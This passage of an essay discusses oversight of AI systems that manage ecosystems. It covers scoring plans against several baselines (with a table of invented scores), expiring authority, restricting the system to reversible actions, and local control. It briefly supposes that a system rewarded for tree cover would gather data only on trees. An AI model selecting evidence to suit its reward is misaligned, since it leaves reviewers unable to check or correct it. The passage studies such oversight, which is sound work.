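One remedy is to score every plan against several baselines. The figures below are invented scores for the oak woodland.

| Plan | Modelled forest without people | Woodland of 1800 | Forest suited to the climate of 2080 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fire out | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.2 |
| Burn everywhere | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Burn half | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

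A planner using only the first baseline would keep fire out. Using the average score would lead to burning everywhere, while a cautious rule that ranks plans by their lowest score would lead to burning half. Using several baselines therefore exposes the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, and the rule for combining them can also become fixed. Under the cautious rule, a low score on any one baseline can rule out a plan. Including the Oostvaardersplassen's past as open water, for example, would rule out most plans for the reserve. It is probably better for the system to show people the separate columns and let them choose. Chapman and colleagues describe methods for learning under several conflicting objectives, which are most useful when nobody has agreed on the weights.

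Review dates are useful and take little effort to set, but an official short of time can simply renew whatever the system recommends. Under a stronger rule, the system's authority to make major changes would expire on a set date unless someone gave reasons for renewing it. Reviewers also need evidence that the system didn't select. If it was rewarded for tree cover, it may have collected ten years of data on trees and none on insects. Each review should also keep the original reference on record.

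Restricting a system to reversible actions limits the damage from a bad baseline. The system could open a sluice for a week but would need permission to fell old trees. Waiting can also cause irreversible loss, as it does for the Klamath oaks, so the system should have to ask permission for any irreversible loss it predicts, including loss it would cause by doing nothing.

Local authority limits how far one mistake can spread. *In the Garden of Anthropos* (Labrou and Montsenigos, 2023) argues for AI systems that belong to a particular place and draw on its residents' knowledge. It also warns that models learn from past measurements, which become less reliable as conditions change. Residents are often the first to notice such a change. But if a hundred local offices buy the same software, they will share its baseline unless they can change the reward, and many won't have the staff to do it.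 Chapman's group expects large technology companies to build many of these systems, which could make it harder to establish who is responsible when one fails.

A local office can also choose a low baseline for convenience, as European governments might if they didn't have to compare their standards for rivers. A national minimum standard against irreversible losses would prevent the worst of this. Above that minimum, the Karuk Tribe could aim for acorns while the managers of a neighbouring forest aimed for old firs, and each could see how the other's choice turned out.
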